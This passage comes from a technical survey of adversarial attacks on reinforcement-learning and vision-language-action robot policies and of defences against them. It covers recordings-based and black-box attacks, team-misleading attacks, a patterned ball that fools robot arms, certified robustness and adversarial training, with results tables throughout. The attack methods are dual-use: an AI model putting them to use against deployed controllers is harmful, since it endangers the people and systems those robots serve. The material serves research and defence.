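|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | 0.05 to 0.20 | 1.14 | 80.60 | 124.80 |
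| CarRun | 0.05 to 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.88 | 256.62 |
| DroneCircle | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.16 | 27.18 | 54.82 |
| DroneRun | 0.05 to 0.20 | 0.00 | 8.68 | 256.14 |
| MetaDrive | 0.003 to 0.007 | 0.01 | 7.73 | 11.93 |

In 12 of the 15 conditions, the attack caused more cost than every baseline with the same access to the victim, but in these simulations those baselines were all random noise. Noise caused more cost in the other three conditions, which were CarRun at the smallest budget and DroneRun at the two smallest.

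In 7 of the 12 conditions, including all three on MetaDrive, the attack also beat two attacks that use the victim's critics, the networks that predict its future reward and cost. As with SimBA and PGD in the previous section, this suggests that the attacks with more access to the victim don't exploit it well.

The next table shows the effects of the score and the substitute separately, with a budget of 0.10. The scrambled score comes from training on shuffled labels, so it doesn't separate the expert from the learner.

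| Perturbation | CarCircle | CarRun | DroneCircle | DroneRun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 39.1 | 34.0 | 11.7 | 128.8 |
| Scrambled score, victim's gradients | 52.8 | 49.8 | 14.9 | 83.9 |
| Learned score, victim's gradients | 100.7 | 70.2 | 68.8 | 267.1 |
| Learned score, substitute's gradients | 96.8 | 58.5 | 43.2 | 65.6 |

The learned score clearly helps in every task. On CarCircle, the substitute's gradients work almost as well as the victim's, but on DroneRun they have only a quarter of the effect that the victim's gradients have, and do less harm than noise. The attack fails on DroneRun mainly because the perturbations don't transfer to the victim.

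The attack can also work with recordings of a different controller. Fan and colleagues paired controllers trained independently for the same Bullet tasks and attacked one using recordings of the other. Across 11 pairs and three limits on the size of the input change, the victim's median loss of reward was 1.03 times its loss when the attack used its own recordings. The attack did more damage than noise in 25 of these 33 conditions with the other controller's recordings, and in 19 (58%) with the victim's own. The main experiment's figure was 80%, so that result may depend partly on the choice of victims.

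### A small robot on an indoor track

Fan and colleagues also attacked a real wheeled robot as it drove 300-step stretches of an indoor track. Its policy takes 130 numbers as input, of which 128 summarise the camera image and two give speed and turning rate. The attacker changed each number by up to 0.1. This simulates an intruder in the software between the camera and the policy. The researchers did not try to fool the camera itself.

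The cost here is the share of the 300 steps in which the robot broke a speed or turning limit or had already left the track, so leaving early raises the cost. MAD here is the simplest form of the attack from the previous section, which moves the action as far as possible.

| Perturbation | Source of gradients | Runs that left the track | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 of 20 | 9.0% |
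| Random noise | None | 0 of 5 | 8.0% |
| MAD | Substitute | 4 of 10 | 34.7% |
| Constraint score | Substitute | 17 of 19 | 65.2% |
| MAD | Victim | 5 of 5 | 83.9% |
| Constraint score | Victim | 5 of 5 | 81.9% |

This is a better test than the simulations because MAD through the substitute is a much stronger baseline than noise. The two objectives did equally well with the victim's gradients, but with the substitute's gradients, MAD lost more than half of its effect and the constraint score lost about a fifth. An attack that aims for a particular bad outcome may depend less on the details of the victim's network than one that changes the action as much as possible.

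There were few runs, and the experimenters ran the methods in blocks instead of alternating them, so conditions may have changed between blocks. But the constraint score also caused higher cost than the substitute-based methods in all four comparisons within a single session.

### Hardened controllers and spoiled recordings

For each task, Liu, Guo and colleagues had released six controllers trained to resist perturbations. They trained three on perturbed observations and the other three with state-adversarial regularisation, which penalises a policy when a small perturbation could change its action. The table shows the effect of the recordings-based attack with a budget of 0.10.

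| Controller | CarCircle | DroneCircle | DroneRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Trained against reward-raising attacks | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| Trained against cost-raising attacks | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| Trained with random noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| Regularised, variant "kl" | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| Regularised, variant "klmc" | **0.8** | **9.9** | **0.0** |
| Regularised, variant "klmr" | 31.3 | 13.8 | Excluded |

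Training on perturbed observations protected CarCircle controllers well against noise but only slightly against this attack. On DroneRun, it seems to have made the controller more vulnerable, although the undefended controller's cost was low there partly because the substitute matched it poorly. Regularisation lowered the cost everywhere, but on DroneRun it also reduced the undisturbed return from 1,137 to 553, and Fan and colleagues left out the "klmr" controller there because it earned almost no reward.

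The owner of the recordings could instead spoil them before release by adding noise or mixing in episodes of random behaviour. On DroneCircle, this reduced the reward the victim lost to the attack in 14 of 15 conditions, but it also made the recordings much less useful to honest users, since a policy that imitated them earned at most 387, compared with 740 before. On DroneRun, spoiling the recordings made the victim lose 2.4 to 25 times as much reward at the two smaller budgets.

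More cautious driving also helped. CarRun controllers trained with a different algorithm, FOCOPS, drove more slowly and earned rewards of 721 to 794 instead of 853. They incurred no cost at budgets up to 0.10 and costs of 29 to 68 at 0.20, compared with 257 for the undefended controller.

### Recordings of what the attacker wants

An attacker may want the victim to do something specific instead of just failing, such as slowing a car at a certain crossing. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation* (Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma, 2024) presents the Behavior Imitation Attack (BIA) for this purpose. The attacker's recordings show the desired behaviour rather than the victim's.

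BIA trains an adversary network that alters the victim's observations. A discriminator learns to distinguish the victim's resulting behaviour from the recordings, and the adversary receives a reward when the discriminator fails. As with the learned adversary in the previous section, the attacker needs no gradients through the victim.

In Yamabe and colleagues' black-box version, the discriminator compares observations and actions, while in their "no-box" version it compares only successive observations. In both, the victim must act under perturbation throughout the adversary's training, so "no-box" refers to what the attacker can read and doesn't imply less interaction with the victim.

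The tests used Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Each victim policy had learned the opposite of the attacker's task. The attacker had 20 recordings and could change each standardised input by up to 0.3. The table gives the reward for the attacker's task.

| Attacker's task | Policy trained for it | Noise | PGD, victim's weights | BIA, black-box | BIA, no-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
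| Close window | 4,543 | 947 | 1,666 | 3,962 | 4,036 |
| Open window | 4,508 | 322 | 515 | 566 | 557 |
| Close drawer | 4,868 | 1,069 | 2,891 | 4,760 | 4,626 |
| Open drawer | 4,713 | 841 | 953 | 1,556 | 1,445 |
| Unlock door | 4,690 | 391 | 531 | 3,336 | 3,123 |

BIA could make an arm trained to open a window close it instead, but not the other way round. Yamabe and colleagues think that some pairs of behaviours are too different for the attack to work. Not seeing the victim's actions made little difference, probably because actions in these tasks have predictable results, so the attacker can infer each one from the next observation. Four recordings worked almost as well as 20. The attack is weaker against policies that read images.

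Because a defender can't know which behaviour an attacker will choose, Yamabe and colleagues propose regularising the policy most strongly at the start of an episode, when a wrong action affects everything that follows. Their controllers averaged 28.2% more reward on their own tasks than uniformly regularised ones. They report comparable robustness, but in the close-drawer task the best attack scored 4,860 points against their controller and 4 against the uniformly regularised one.

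### Teams that must agree

When several policies work as a team, an attacker can choose which of them to mislead. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents AdapAM, which picks one team member at every step and the action that would hurt the team most. It computes the perturbation on an imitator trained on that member's observed behaviour and relies on the same perturbation working on the real policy.

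AdapAM misleads one well-chosen member of a team. In a StarCraft battle with a team of eight, it cut the win rate from 100% to 0%. Random noise on all eight members cut it to 6%, with perturbations almost three times as large as AdapAM's. With a team of 27, the win rate was 28% under AdapAM and 23% under random noise on every member. Misleading one member is therefore nearly as harmful as disturbing the whole team, and harder to notice.

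Chen and colleagues call their setting strictly black-box because the attacker sees only the victims' observations and actions. But their training procedure also uses the environment's state and the team's reward, and the victims have to act in the environment while the attacker learns whom to target.

In *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025) study how much harm an attacker can do with too little information to imitate any of the agents. Their attack gives team members conflicting views of the situation. If each StarCraft unit's input shows a different enemy as the weakest, the team no longer concentrates its fire.

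The Misalign attack needs only observations. The attacker trains a network to predict each member's observation from the other members' observations, then perturbs the observations to make this prediction as wrong as possible. Recordings of 1,000 steps can be enough.

Their Hadamard attack needs no data. It gives each member a fixed pattern of +ε and −ε. Any two patterns are perpendicular, meaning that multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results gives zero. For three members with four inputs each, the patterns could be (+, +, +, +), (+, −, +, −) and (+, +, −, −). The pattern length must be a power of two, so when members have 15 inputs, the attack changes only eight of them.

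| Attack | What the attacker learns from | Victim takes part in preparation | What the attacker reads during the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint score | Recorded observations and actions, plus a matching environment | No | Observations |
| BIA, no-box | Recordings of the desired behaviour, plus the victim's observations | Yes | Observations |
| AdapAM | Victims' observations and actions, team reward | Yes | State and observations |
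| Misalign | Recorded observations | No | All members' observations |
| Hadamard | Nothing | No | Nothing |

Andam and colleagues tested 22 tasks. In 6 of the 10 food-gathering tasks, at least one of their attacks matched or beat an attack that used an imitator. Their Misalign attack also beat the imitator-based attack at many budgets in most of the six StarCraft tasks, and came close to a white-box attack in two of them. Their Hadamard attack was barely better than noise in three of the six.

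The imitator in these tests learned from only 5,000 steps, the same amount of data as Misalign. Inkawhich and colleagues' Atari imitator learned from up to about 5.3 million recorded moves. So the comparison favours Misalign when recordings are scarce, but doesn't show which attack is better when they are plentiful.

### A textured ball on the table

Many newer robots run vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked two of these models, Pi0 and RDT, without using their weights or gradients. Both models learned by imitating demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning.

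The attacker places a ball with a 3 cm radius and a specially designed surface pattern in view of the robot's cameras. The pattern has 128 × 128 coloured pixels, or 49,152 numbers, and testing one version means running a whole task in a simulator. Estimating a single gradient by finite differences, which change one number at a time, would take 98,304 runs. Yang and colleagues instead move all the numbers up or down at random, run the task, then run it again with every number moved the opposite way. The difference between the two results gives a rough estimate of the gradient. They repeat this 500 times for each pairing of model and task, with an objective that combines task failure, deviation from the usual path and jerky movement.

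In simulation, the ball lowered average success rates across 13 tasks by 31 to 40 percentage points. It still lowered success by 14 to 19 points when it was visible to only one camera. On a real two-armed robot performing five tasks, the ball cut RDT's average success rate from 43.2% to 17.6% and Pi0's from 60.2% to 28.4%.

The attacker doesn't have to touch the robot's software during the attack, whereas Fan and colleagues' attacker has to intercept every observation. But the ball is plainly visible, so this isn't a small perturbation in the earlier sense. The experiments also compare scenes with the patterned ball only to scenes without a ball. A plain ball might have confused the robots too, so it isn't clear how much of the drop comes from the pattern.

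Other recent tests cover different kinds of access. *When Alignment Fails* (2025) adds black-box noise to the camera images of vision-language-action models, and *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) uses queries to design patches that steer such a model towards a chosen action. Kalra, Patil and colleagues attacked smaller robot policies that also learned from demonstrations in *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (2025). Perturbations transferred from other policies reduced success by up to 88% in a lifting task and up to 100% in another, so transfer can work against policies trained without a reward.

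## Proving that no small change flips the action

Attacks such as the search for a single pixel give only an upper bound on the smallest perturbation that flips an action, while a proof, or certificate, gives a lower bound.

Suppose an attack flips a policy's action with a perturbation of size 0.030, and a certificate proves that no perturbation up to 0.012 can flip it. The smallest perturbation that flips the action is then between 0.012 and 0.030. An attacker with a budget of 0.030 can flip the action and one with a budget of 0.010 can't, but it is unknown whether a budget of 0.020 is enough. A better attack might find a flip at 0.020 and lower the upper bound, or a tighter proof might rule one out and raise the lower bound. More failed attacks at 0.020 wouldn't change either bound, because they don't prove that no flip exists.

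Both bounds must also apply to the same policy and use the same measure of size. For a DQN with 28,224 inputs, changing every input by 0.012 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 0.012 × 168 = 2.0. A certificate for Euclidean lengths up to 0.012 therefore covers equal changes to all inputs only up to about 0.00007 each. A certificate for changes of up to 0.012 per input does cover every perturbation with a Euclidean length up to 0.012, because no single input can change by more than the perturbation's length.

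### Following a range through the network

A tester who has the weights can use bound propagation. They start with the range of values each input could have within the budget and calculate, layer by layer, how far each action's score could move.

Suppose a policy takes one input, *x*, currently 0.50, and has two hidden units, *A* = max(0, *x* − 0.20) and *B* = max(0, *x* − 0.55). The score for "right" is 2*A*, and the score for "stay" is 0.30 + *B*.

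| Budget | *x* | *A* | *B* | "Right" | "Stay" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.20 to 0.40 | 0 to 0.05 | 0.40 to 0.80 | 0.30 to 0.35 |
| 0.12 | 0.38 to 0.62 | 0.18 to 0.42 | 0 to 0.07 | 0.36 to 0.84 | 0.30 to 0.37 |

With a budget of 0.10, the lowest possible score for "right" is above the highest possible score for "stay", so no perturbation flips the action. With a budget of 0.12, the ranges overlap and the proof fails, even though the action flips only when *x* falls below 0.35, which takes a change of 0.15. The proof fails because it compares the score for "right" at *x* = 0.38 with the score for "stay" at *x* = 0.62, and *x* can't have both values at once.

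Fast-Lin, published by Weng and colleagues in 2018, gives tighter bounds by also tracking how each unit depends on the input. A rectifier unit whose input can't change sign within the budget is linear and needs no approximation. If the input could have either sign, the method bounds the unit's output between two parallel lines. For an input *z* between −1 and 3, these are 0.75*z* and 0.75*z* + 0.75. Every score then has linear bounds, so the tester can find the worst case with the formula for linear margins. Applied to the difference between the two scores in the example, the method certifies every budget up to the true distance of 0.15. In a deep network, the gaps between the lines add up, so the largest budget the method can certify is usually smaller than the smallest change that flips the action.

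Lütjens, Everett and How (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use these bounds to choose actions. Their defence, CARRL, assumes that the true observation may lie anywhere within ε of the one received. For each action, it computes the lowest value that the network could assign within that range, then takes the action whose guaranteed value is highest. The budget can differ between inputs, since a position and a speed have different units. A robot approaching a pedestrian might face these choices:

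| Action | Value at the received observation | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|
| Straight on | **0.80** | 0.10 |
| Slightly left | 0.75 | **0.60** |
| Sharp left | 0.50 | 0.45 |

An ordinary DQN goes straight, and CARRL turns slightly left. CARRL's guarantee is about the action's value, so a perturbation may still flip its choice from one safe action to another. The guarantee also relies on the network's estimate of that value, which may be wrong.

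Lütjens and colleagues tested CARRL on a simulated robot that chose among 11 headings while another agent moved nearby. Collisions became rarer as ε rose, both under random noise and under a gradient-sign attack that pushed the robot towards its worst-rated action. But above about ε = 0.1, the robot ran away from the other agent and never reached its goal. The researchers attributed this to inaccurate values for situations that were rare in training. Even with accurate values, a robot that plans for the worst case may have no action that rules out a collision.

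In a pole-balancing task, noise of up to 0.25 on every input cut an ordinary DQN's return from 199 to 141. CARRL with ε = 0.05 raised it to 180, even though the noise was up to five times larger than ε and so fell outside the guarantee. In the robot task, CARRL took about 20 milliseconds per decision, compared with 1 millisecond for the plain network, which had only two hidden layers of 64 units.

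Schott and colleagues also describe work by Nie and colleagues (2024), who designed a policy network whose outputs can change only at a limited rate as the input changes. If no score can change by more than *L* times the size of the perturbation, then no perturbation smaller than the margin between the top two scores divided by 2*L* can flip the action. With a margin of 0.08 and *L* = 1, the certified radius is 0.04.

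### Voting under noise

Randomised smoothing only requires running the policy, so a tester can use it without seeing the weights. It became a standard way to certify image classifiers after work by Cohen and colleagues in 2019.

1. The tester adds Gaussian noise, drawn from a bell curve with spread σ, to every input.
2. They query the policy on the noisy observation and record its action.
3. They repeat this many times, and the action with the most votes becomes the action of a new, smoothed policy.
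4. They convert the vote shares of the top two actions, *p*₁ and *p*₂, into a radius.

The formula is

radius = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂))

Φ(*x*) is the fraction of a normal distribution that lies below the point *x* standard deviations above its mean, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the vote shares are 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is (0.1/2) × (1.28 − (−1.28)) = 0.128.

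The formula works because a perturbation only shifts the cloud of noisy observations. Two clouds with nearby centres overlap heavily, so the vote can't change abruptly. In the worst case, the boundary between the two actions is flat and the perturbation moves the cloud directly towards it. If 90% of the cloud lies on one side, the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from the centre, or 0.128, and moving the cloud that far splits the vote evenly. For a boundary of any other shape, the perturbation must be at least as long to split the vote.

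The tester can only estimate the vote shares from a sample, so a cautious tester replaces the measured share with the lowest value that the sample makes plausible. The table uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, with 95% confidence and a measured share of 0.9 for one of two actions.

| Noisy copies | Share after allowing for error | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.778 | 0.076 |
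| 10,000 | 0.888 | 0.121 |
| No sampling error | 0.900 | 0.128 |

Even if all 10,000 votes agreed, this calculation would give a share of only 0.988 and a radius of 0.225. A larger radius requires more samples, a sharper bound or more noise. Unlike bound propagation, the method leaves a small chance that the certificate is wrong.

A radius of 0.128 is small for an Atari policy, because a change of that length spread evenly over 28,224 inputs alters each one by less than 0.0008. Huang and colleagues often halved returns with a change of 0.001 per pixel, which has a length of 0.168 and so falls outside the radius. The noise has a length of about 16.8, over 100 times the radius, but a policy can withstand it because random noise rarely points in a harmful direction.

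The certificate also covers only the smoothed policy. A change of 0.01 might flip the original policy's action, even at an observation where the smoothed policy has a certified radius of 0.128. To benefit from the certificate, the owner has to deploy the smoothed policy, with its noise and extra evaluations.

### Freeway and Pong

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) adapted smoothing to DQNs in *CROP*. Their smoothed policy averages each action's Q-value over the noisy copies and takes the action with the highest average. The radius formula needs numbers between 0 and 1, so they estimated the range of the Q-values from sample games, clipped any value outside it, and rescaled. The clipping keeps the certificate valid even if the estimated range is too narrow.

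Suppose Q-values range from 0 to 10 and the top two averages are 6 and 5. With σ = 0.1, the radius is 0.05 × (Φ⁻¹(0.6) − Φ⁻¹(0.5)) = 0.013, and allowing for sampling error with 10,000 noisy copies reduces it to just under 0.010. If the averages differ by less than about 2.4% of the range, there is no certificate. If the policy instead took a vote and the first action came out ahead in 90% of the noisy copies, the radius would be about 0.12, however small the lead in each copy.

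More noise makes the averages change more slowly as the observation changes, but also brings them closer together, so each policy has a best value of σ. Wu and colleagues looked for this value on two Atari games, using policies from six training methods, over ten episodes of 500 steps. They left CARRL out of these tests because it works only with few inputs.

In the game Freeway, an ordinary DQN's radius stayed low at every noise level, and its score dropped quickly as the noise increased. RadialRL, which trains a policy against worst-case perturbations, did best at σ = 1.0, with a radius of 1.6. Two policies trained with state-adversarial regularisation reached radii above 2.0 at σ = 4.0. Changing one greyscale pixel from black to white is a perturbation of length 1, and changing two is a perturbation of length 1.41, so with a radius of 1.6, no change to one or two pixels can flip the action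 at that step.

Radii in Pong were much smaller, and most policies did best with σ between 0.01 and 0.03. The radius was small while the ball flew towards the opponent, grew as the ball came back, and shrank again once the ball had left the screen. The action was therefore often easiest to flip when a flip would do little harm. Reporting only the smallest radius in a game would make the policy look more fragile than it is.

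Evaluating 10,000 noisy copies took 2 to 9 seconds per step, far longer than the 67 milliseconds between an Atari policy's moves. So a smoothed policy like this can't play in real time unless it uses far fewer copies, which would shrink the radius.

### From actions to return

If the attacker's budget is below the smallest radius in an episode, no action changes, and in a game without randomness the return stays the same. With a larger budget, some actions can change, and each change leads to situations the original episode never reached.

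Wu and colleagues use a search tree to find a return that the policy is guaranteed to reach under attack. At every step, they compute a radius for each alternative action. Input changes smaller than that radius can't make the policy take that action. The search follows the original action and every alternative whose radius is within the attacker's limit, computes new radii along each path, and plays every path to the end. The lowest return it finds is the guaranteed return. If an attack could change the action at two steps, with one alternative each time, there would be four paths. If these returned 5, 4, 4 and 2 points, the guaranteed return would be 2.

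The number of paths can double at every step, so the searches covered only 200 steps and still took between a few hours and five days. In Freeway, with a budget of 1.2 per step, RadialRL's policy was guaranteed at least 2 points at σ = 0.75 but only 1 at σ = 1.0. With a budget of 0.001, a regularised policy was guaranteed at least 3 points at σ = 0.005 and 1 with much more noise. In Pong, the search guaranteed a return above zero only for small budgets and little noise.

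Over a wide range of budgets, the guaranteed return equalled the return the policy earned under a PGD attack. The worst possible return can be no lower than the guarantee and no higher than the return under attack, so at these budgets it is known exactly, apart from sampling error.

That exception matters more here than for a single action. Each certificate has a 5% chance of error, so if *N* states are open to attack, the confidence in the whole tree is only 0.95 to the power *N*, which falls below one half at 14 states. Wu and colleagues argue that *N* is usually small because real attackers can disturb only a few steps, but their definition of the attacker allows a perturbation at every step. The problem is easy to fix, since cutting the chance of error per state from 1 in 20 to 1 in 100,000 only doubles the allowance for sampling error.

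### An attacker who watches and adapts

Wu and colleagues also offer a cheaper certificate that needs no tree. The policy adds noise once at every step and takes whatever action results. The tester plays 10,000 such games without an attack and ranks their returns. If the attacker can add a perturbation of length ε at each of *H* steps, the total length is at most ε√*H*, and the median return under attack is at least the return at percentile

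Φ(−ε√*H* / σ)

of the undisturbed games. With σ = 1, ε = 0.05 and 500 steps, this is the 13th percentile. But the proof requires the attacker to fix every perturbation in advance, and a real attacker can watch the policy and adapt.

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, explain why the standard proof fails when an attacker can react to the policy's earlier actions. Suppose the policy tends to go right when noise raises its first reading. The attacker can't see the noise but can see which way the policy moves, and might push the second reading up after a move to the right and down after a move to the left. The shift in the second reading then depends on the noise in the first. If the two readings are plotted against each other over many episodes, the points no longer form a round cloud with a shifted center, which is the only case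 the standard proof covers.

Their proof reduces the adaptive attacker to one who has nothing to adapt to.

1. An attacker who makes random choices does no more harm than one who follows the best fixed rule, because some outcome of those choices must be at least as harmful as the average.
2. Take the last two steps that the attacker perturbs, and hold everything before them fixed. The remaining noise is an ordinary bell curve, equally wide in all directions, so the worst case depends only on the total length of the remaining perturbations. The proof can therefore move all of that length into the earlier step.
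3. Repeating this moves the whole budget into the first step, before the policy has revealed anything, and the standard comparison of two clouds applies.

Suppose the policy reaches some target return with probability *p* when there is noise but no attack, and the attacker's perturbations have a total length of at most *B* over the episode. The probability under attack is then at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *B*/σ)

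If *p* is 0.95 and *B* equals σ, the policy still reaches the target at least 74% of the time, even if the attacker uses the whole budget at the most important moments. Kumar and colleagues construct a one-step game in which an attack achieves exactly this bound, so no better formula can hold for all games. The formula matches the percentile certificate in *CROP* when ε√*H* replaces *B*, so the new proof seems to extend that certificate to adaptive attackers.

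The smoothed policy needs only one noisy evaluation per move, so it runs about as fast as the original. Kumar and colleagues trained their policies with noise and played 10,000 episodes of each task to compute the certificates. They ended each Pong game after one point, usually after about 100 steps. In Pong and pole-balancing, the smoothed policy's guaranteed average return was higher than the return an ordinary policy earned under attack.

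Under attack, the smoothed policies performed much better than the certificates guaranteed. The gap could mean that the certificates were too cautious or that the attack was too weak, so the true worst case lies somewhere between the guaranteed and observed performance.

The method failed on a full game of Pong, which runs until one side has 21 points. The proof has to cover games in which one early perturbation ruins the rest of the game, even though rallies in Pong are nearly independent. An attacker who uses the same perturbation length in each of 21 rallies needs a total budget √21 ≈ 4.6 times as large as for one rally. In the example above, this would lower the guaranteed probability from 74% to 0.2%. Adding 4.6 times as much noise would restore the guarantee only if the policy could still play as well with that noise.

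### Stable policies that play badly

Noise usually lowers a policy's score somewhat, even without an attack. In Freeway, the scores of ordinarily trained policies fell rapidly as σ increased. Policies trained to resist perturbations lost much less, which is one reason their radii were larger.

A large radius doesn't show that a policy plays well. A policy that always took the same action would have an unlimited radius. This may explain part of the difference between the two games, because a Freeway player who keeps walking forward scores points, while a Pong player who ignores the ball soon loses. The regularised Freeway policies kept their scores with a noise of 4.0 on pixels that range from 0 to 1, which hides most of the screen.

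Certificates on return are harder to satisfy with a useless policy, but Kumar and colleagues point out that in a game without randomness, a policy could memorise a winning sequence of moves and ignore the screen, so no perturbation would affect it. They therefore used versions of the Atari games that sometimes repeat the player's previous action at random. The tree search in *CROP* requires a game without randomness, so it can't rule out this kind of memorisation.

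## Training policies to resist perturbations and checking the result

A certificate measures how robust a policy already is, but making the policy more robust usually means changing how it is trained. Several training methods looked successful until someone tested them with a stronger attack, so this section covers both the methods and the tests.

### Practising on perturbed observations

The simplest defence is adversarial training, which came from image classification. The trainer uses an attack such as FGSM to perturb some of the observations the policy learns from.

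Behzadan and Munir tried training policies under attack on several Atari games in 2017. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2020 that this method raised a DQN's Pong score under attack from −21 to −5. The policy still lost, whereas an undisturbed DQN wins by 21 points. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the method with half of the training frames under attack, their Pong policy scored 10 without an attack and −21 with one. On the simulated robot Hopper, a PPO policy trained this way scored 174 without an attack, compared with 3,168 for an ordinary policy.

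One likely reason is that a policy gathers its own training data. A classifier trained on perturbed images still sees every image with its correct label, but a robot that falls whenever the attack begins gets little practice at walking.

Training went better when Zhang and colleagues tested a similar method in 2021. Their Hopper policy earned a reward of 2,755 without an attack, but the strongest of six attacks cut this to 291, less than the 636 that an ordinary policy earned under attack. Zhang and colleagues argue that the attacks used in such training are too weak to prepare a policy for stronger ones.

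### Penalising changes in the output

The state-adversarial regulariser, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2020, doesn't feed the policy perturbed observations. It adds a penalty to the training loss for how far the policy's output could move within the budget. For a DQN, the penalty at an observation *s* is

max( max [*Q*(ŝ, *a*) − *Q*(ŝ, *a*\*)], −*c* )

where *a*\* is the top action at *s*, and the inner maximum runs over every other action *a* and every observation ŝ within the budget. The expression in square brackets is the negative margin that Qu and colleagues' one-pixel attacker tries to raise, so training pushes down what that attacker pushes up.

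In the earlier three-action example, a budget of 0.05 can shrink the chosen action's leads to 0.04 and 0.02, so the inner maximum is −0.02. If *c* is 0.05, the penalty pushes the smallest lead under attack up to 0.05 and no further. Without this limit, the penalty would keep rewarding wider gaps between Q-values, regardless of the actions' true values.

For PPO, the penalty is half the largest value of the sum that the MAD attack maximises. It is based on the theorem that bounds the loss of return in terms of the largest shift in the policy's action probabilities. If the penalty is at most *P* at every observation, no shift can exceed √(*P*/2).

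The theorem guarantees little in practice. In the earlier example, its limit was informative only for shifts below about 0.005. Keeping shifts that small for a robot with one joint would require that no perturbation move the command by more than a hundredth of its spread.

To compute the penalty, the trainer has to find the worst observation within the budget. PGD, or a noisy version of it for PPO, may miss that observation and make the penalty too small. Bound propagation, from the previous section, never underestimates the penalty, and it also provides certificates for the finished policy.

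The table shows average returns in BankHeist, an Atari game about robbing banks in a maze. The budget is one grey level per pixel.

| Training | No attack | Ten-step PGD | Actions proven unchangeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 1,308 | 56 | 0% |
| Half the frames perturbed | 1,126 | 9 | 0% |
| Regularised, using PGD | 1,245 | 1,006 | 0% |
| Regularised, using bounds | 1,235 | **1,232** | 98.4% |

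PGD with 50 steps did no more damage to the policy in the last row. In Pong, both regularised policies won every point under attack, but only the one trained with bounds had a proof of robustness, which covered every action it took. The penalty can also reduce performance somewhat. In Freeway, the policy trained with bounds scored 30 with or without an attack, while an ordinary DQN scored 34 without one.

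### Training against an attacker that also learns

A smooth network can still follow a fragile plan. The policy stored as a lookup table, which an attacker could repeatedly send into a trap, had no network to smooth. Zhang and colleagues therefore proposed alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA) in 2021:

1. They hold the policy fixed and train a learned adversary against it.
2. They hold the attacker fixed, let the policy act on the perturbed observations, and update it with PPO.
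3. They return to step 1, so that the attacker adapts to the improved policy.

In step 2, the policy has to learn from the observations it actually received. Substituting the true ones made the results worse.

They also gave some policies a memory. Suppose a robot's position reading can be wrong by up to 0.2 metres. The robot reads 1.0, drives forward 0.5 metres, and then reads 1.2. Based on the new reading alone, it could be between 1.0 and 1.4. Based on the old reading and the distance driven, it must be between 1.3 and 1.7. A robot that remembers the old reading and the distance can combine these ranges and work out that it is between 1.3 and 1.4.

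Against a fixed attacker, the policy therefore has only partial information, and its best action can depend on all its observations so far. In the grid world with the trap, a controller with eight memory states almost eliminated the attacker's effect. Computing such a controller exactly is feasible only for small problems. For robots, Zhang and colleagues used an LSTM, a network that carries information from one step to the next.

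The next table gives returns for the four-legged robot Ant, with a budget of 0.15. Each method's results come from the policy with median robustness among 21 trained with that method. The last column is the lowest return under six types of attack, which together included hundreds of attackers.

| Training | Memory | No attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | No | 5,687 | −872 |
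| Ordinary PPO | Yes | 5,696 | −513 |
| Perturbed observations | No | 3,469 | −672 |
| Regularised | No | 4,292 | 2,511 |
| ATLA | No | 4,894 | 33 |
| ATLA | Yes | 5,612 | 716 |
| ATLA, regularised | Yes | 5,359 | **3,765** |

Memory alone helps little, and ATLA helps much less than the regulariser on this robot, which has 111 inputs. The combination works best, as it did on the other three robots. On Hopper and Walker, ATLA with memory slightly outperformed the regulariser alone. The paper's text says the same of ATLA without memory, but its table shows the regulariser ahead, by 1,076 to 976 on Hopper and 2,908 to 2,213 on Walker.

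### What a later attack revealed

The same experiments also tested regularised policies of the kind introduced a year earlier. Here are their returns under the attacks known then and under the new learned adversary.

| Robot | No attack | MAD | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,292 | 4,662 | 3,412 | **2,511** |
| Walker | 4,487 | 3,668 | 3,808 | **2,908** |
| HalfCheetah | 3,632 | 3,624 | 3,283 | **3,028** |
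| Hopper | 3,705 | 2,652 | 1,130 | **1,076** |

Testing the regularised Ant policy only with MAD would have shown no loss, which is unsurprising because the regulariser trains the policy against MAD's objective. But the learned adversary cut the policy's return by 41%. The regulariser still helped a lot, since an ordinary Ant policy walked backwards under the same attack.

The algorithm used to train the attacker can change the result. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) compares attackers trained with PPO and with soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses stored experience. A robustly trained Walker policy had a return of 4,323 without an attack, 4,101 under the PPO attacker, and 293 under the SAC attacker, although results under the SAC attacker varied widely. On Hopper, the PPO attacker was stronger, lowering the return to 1,528, while the SAC attacker left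 it at 3,686. Using only one of these algorithms to test both robots would have badly overestimated the robustness of one of the policies.

### How a defence can hide its gradients

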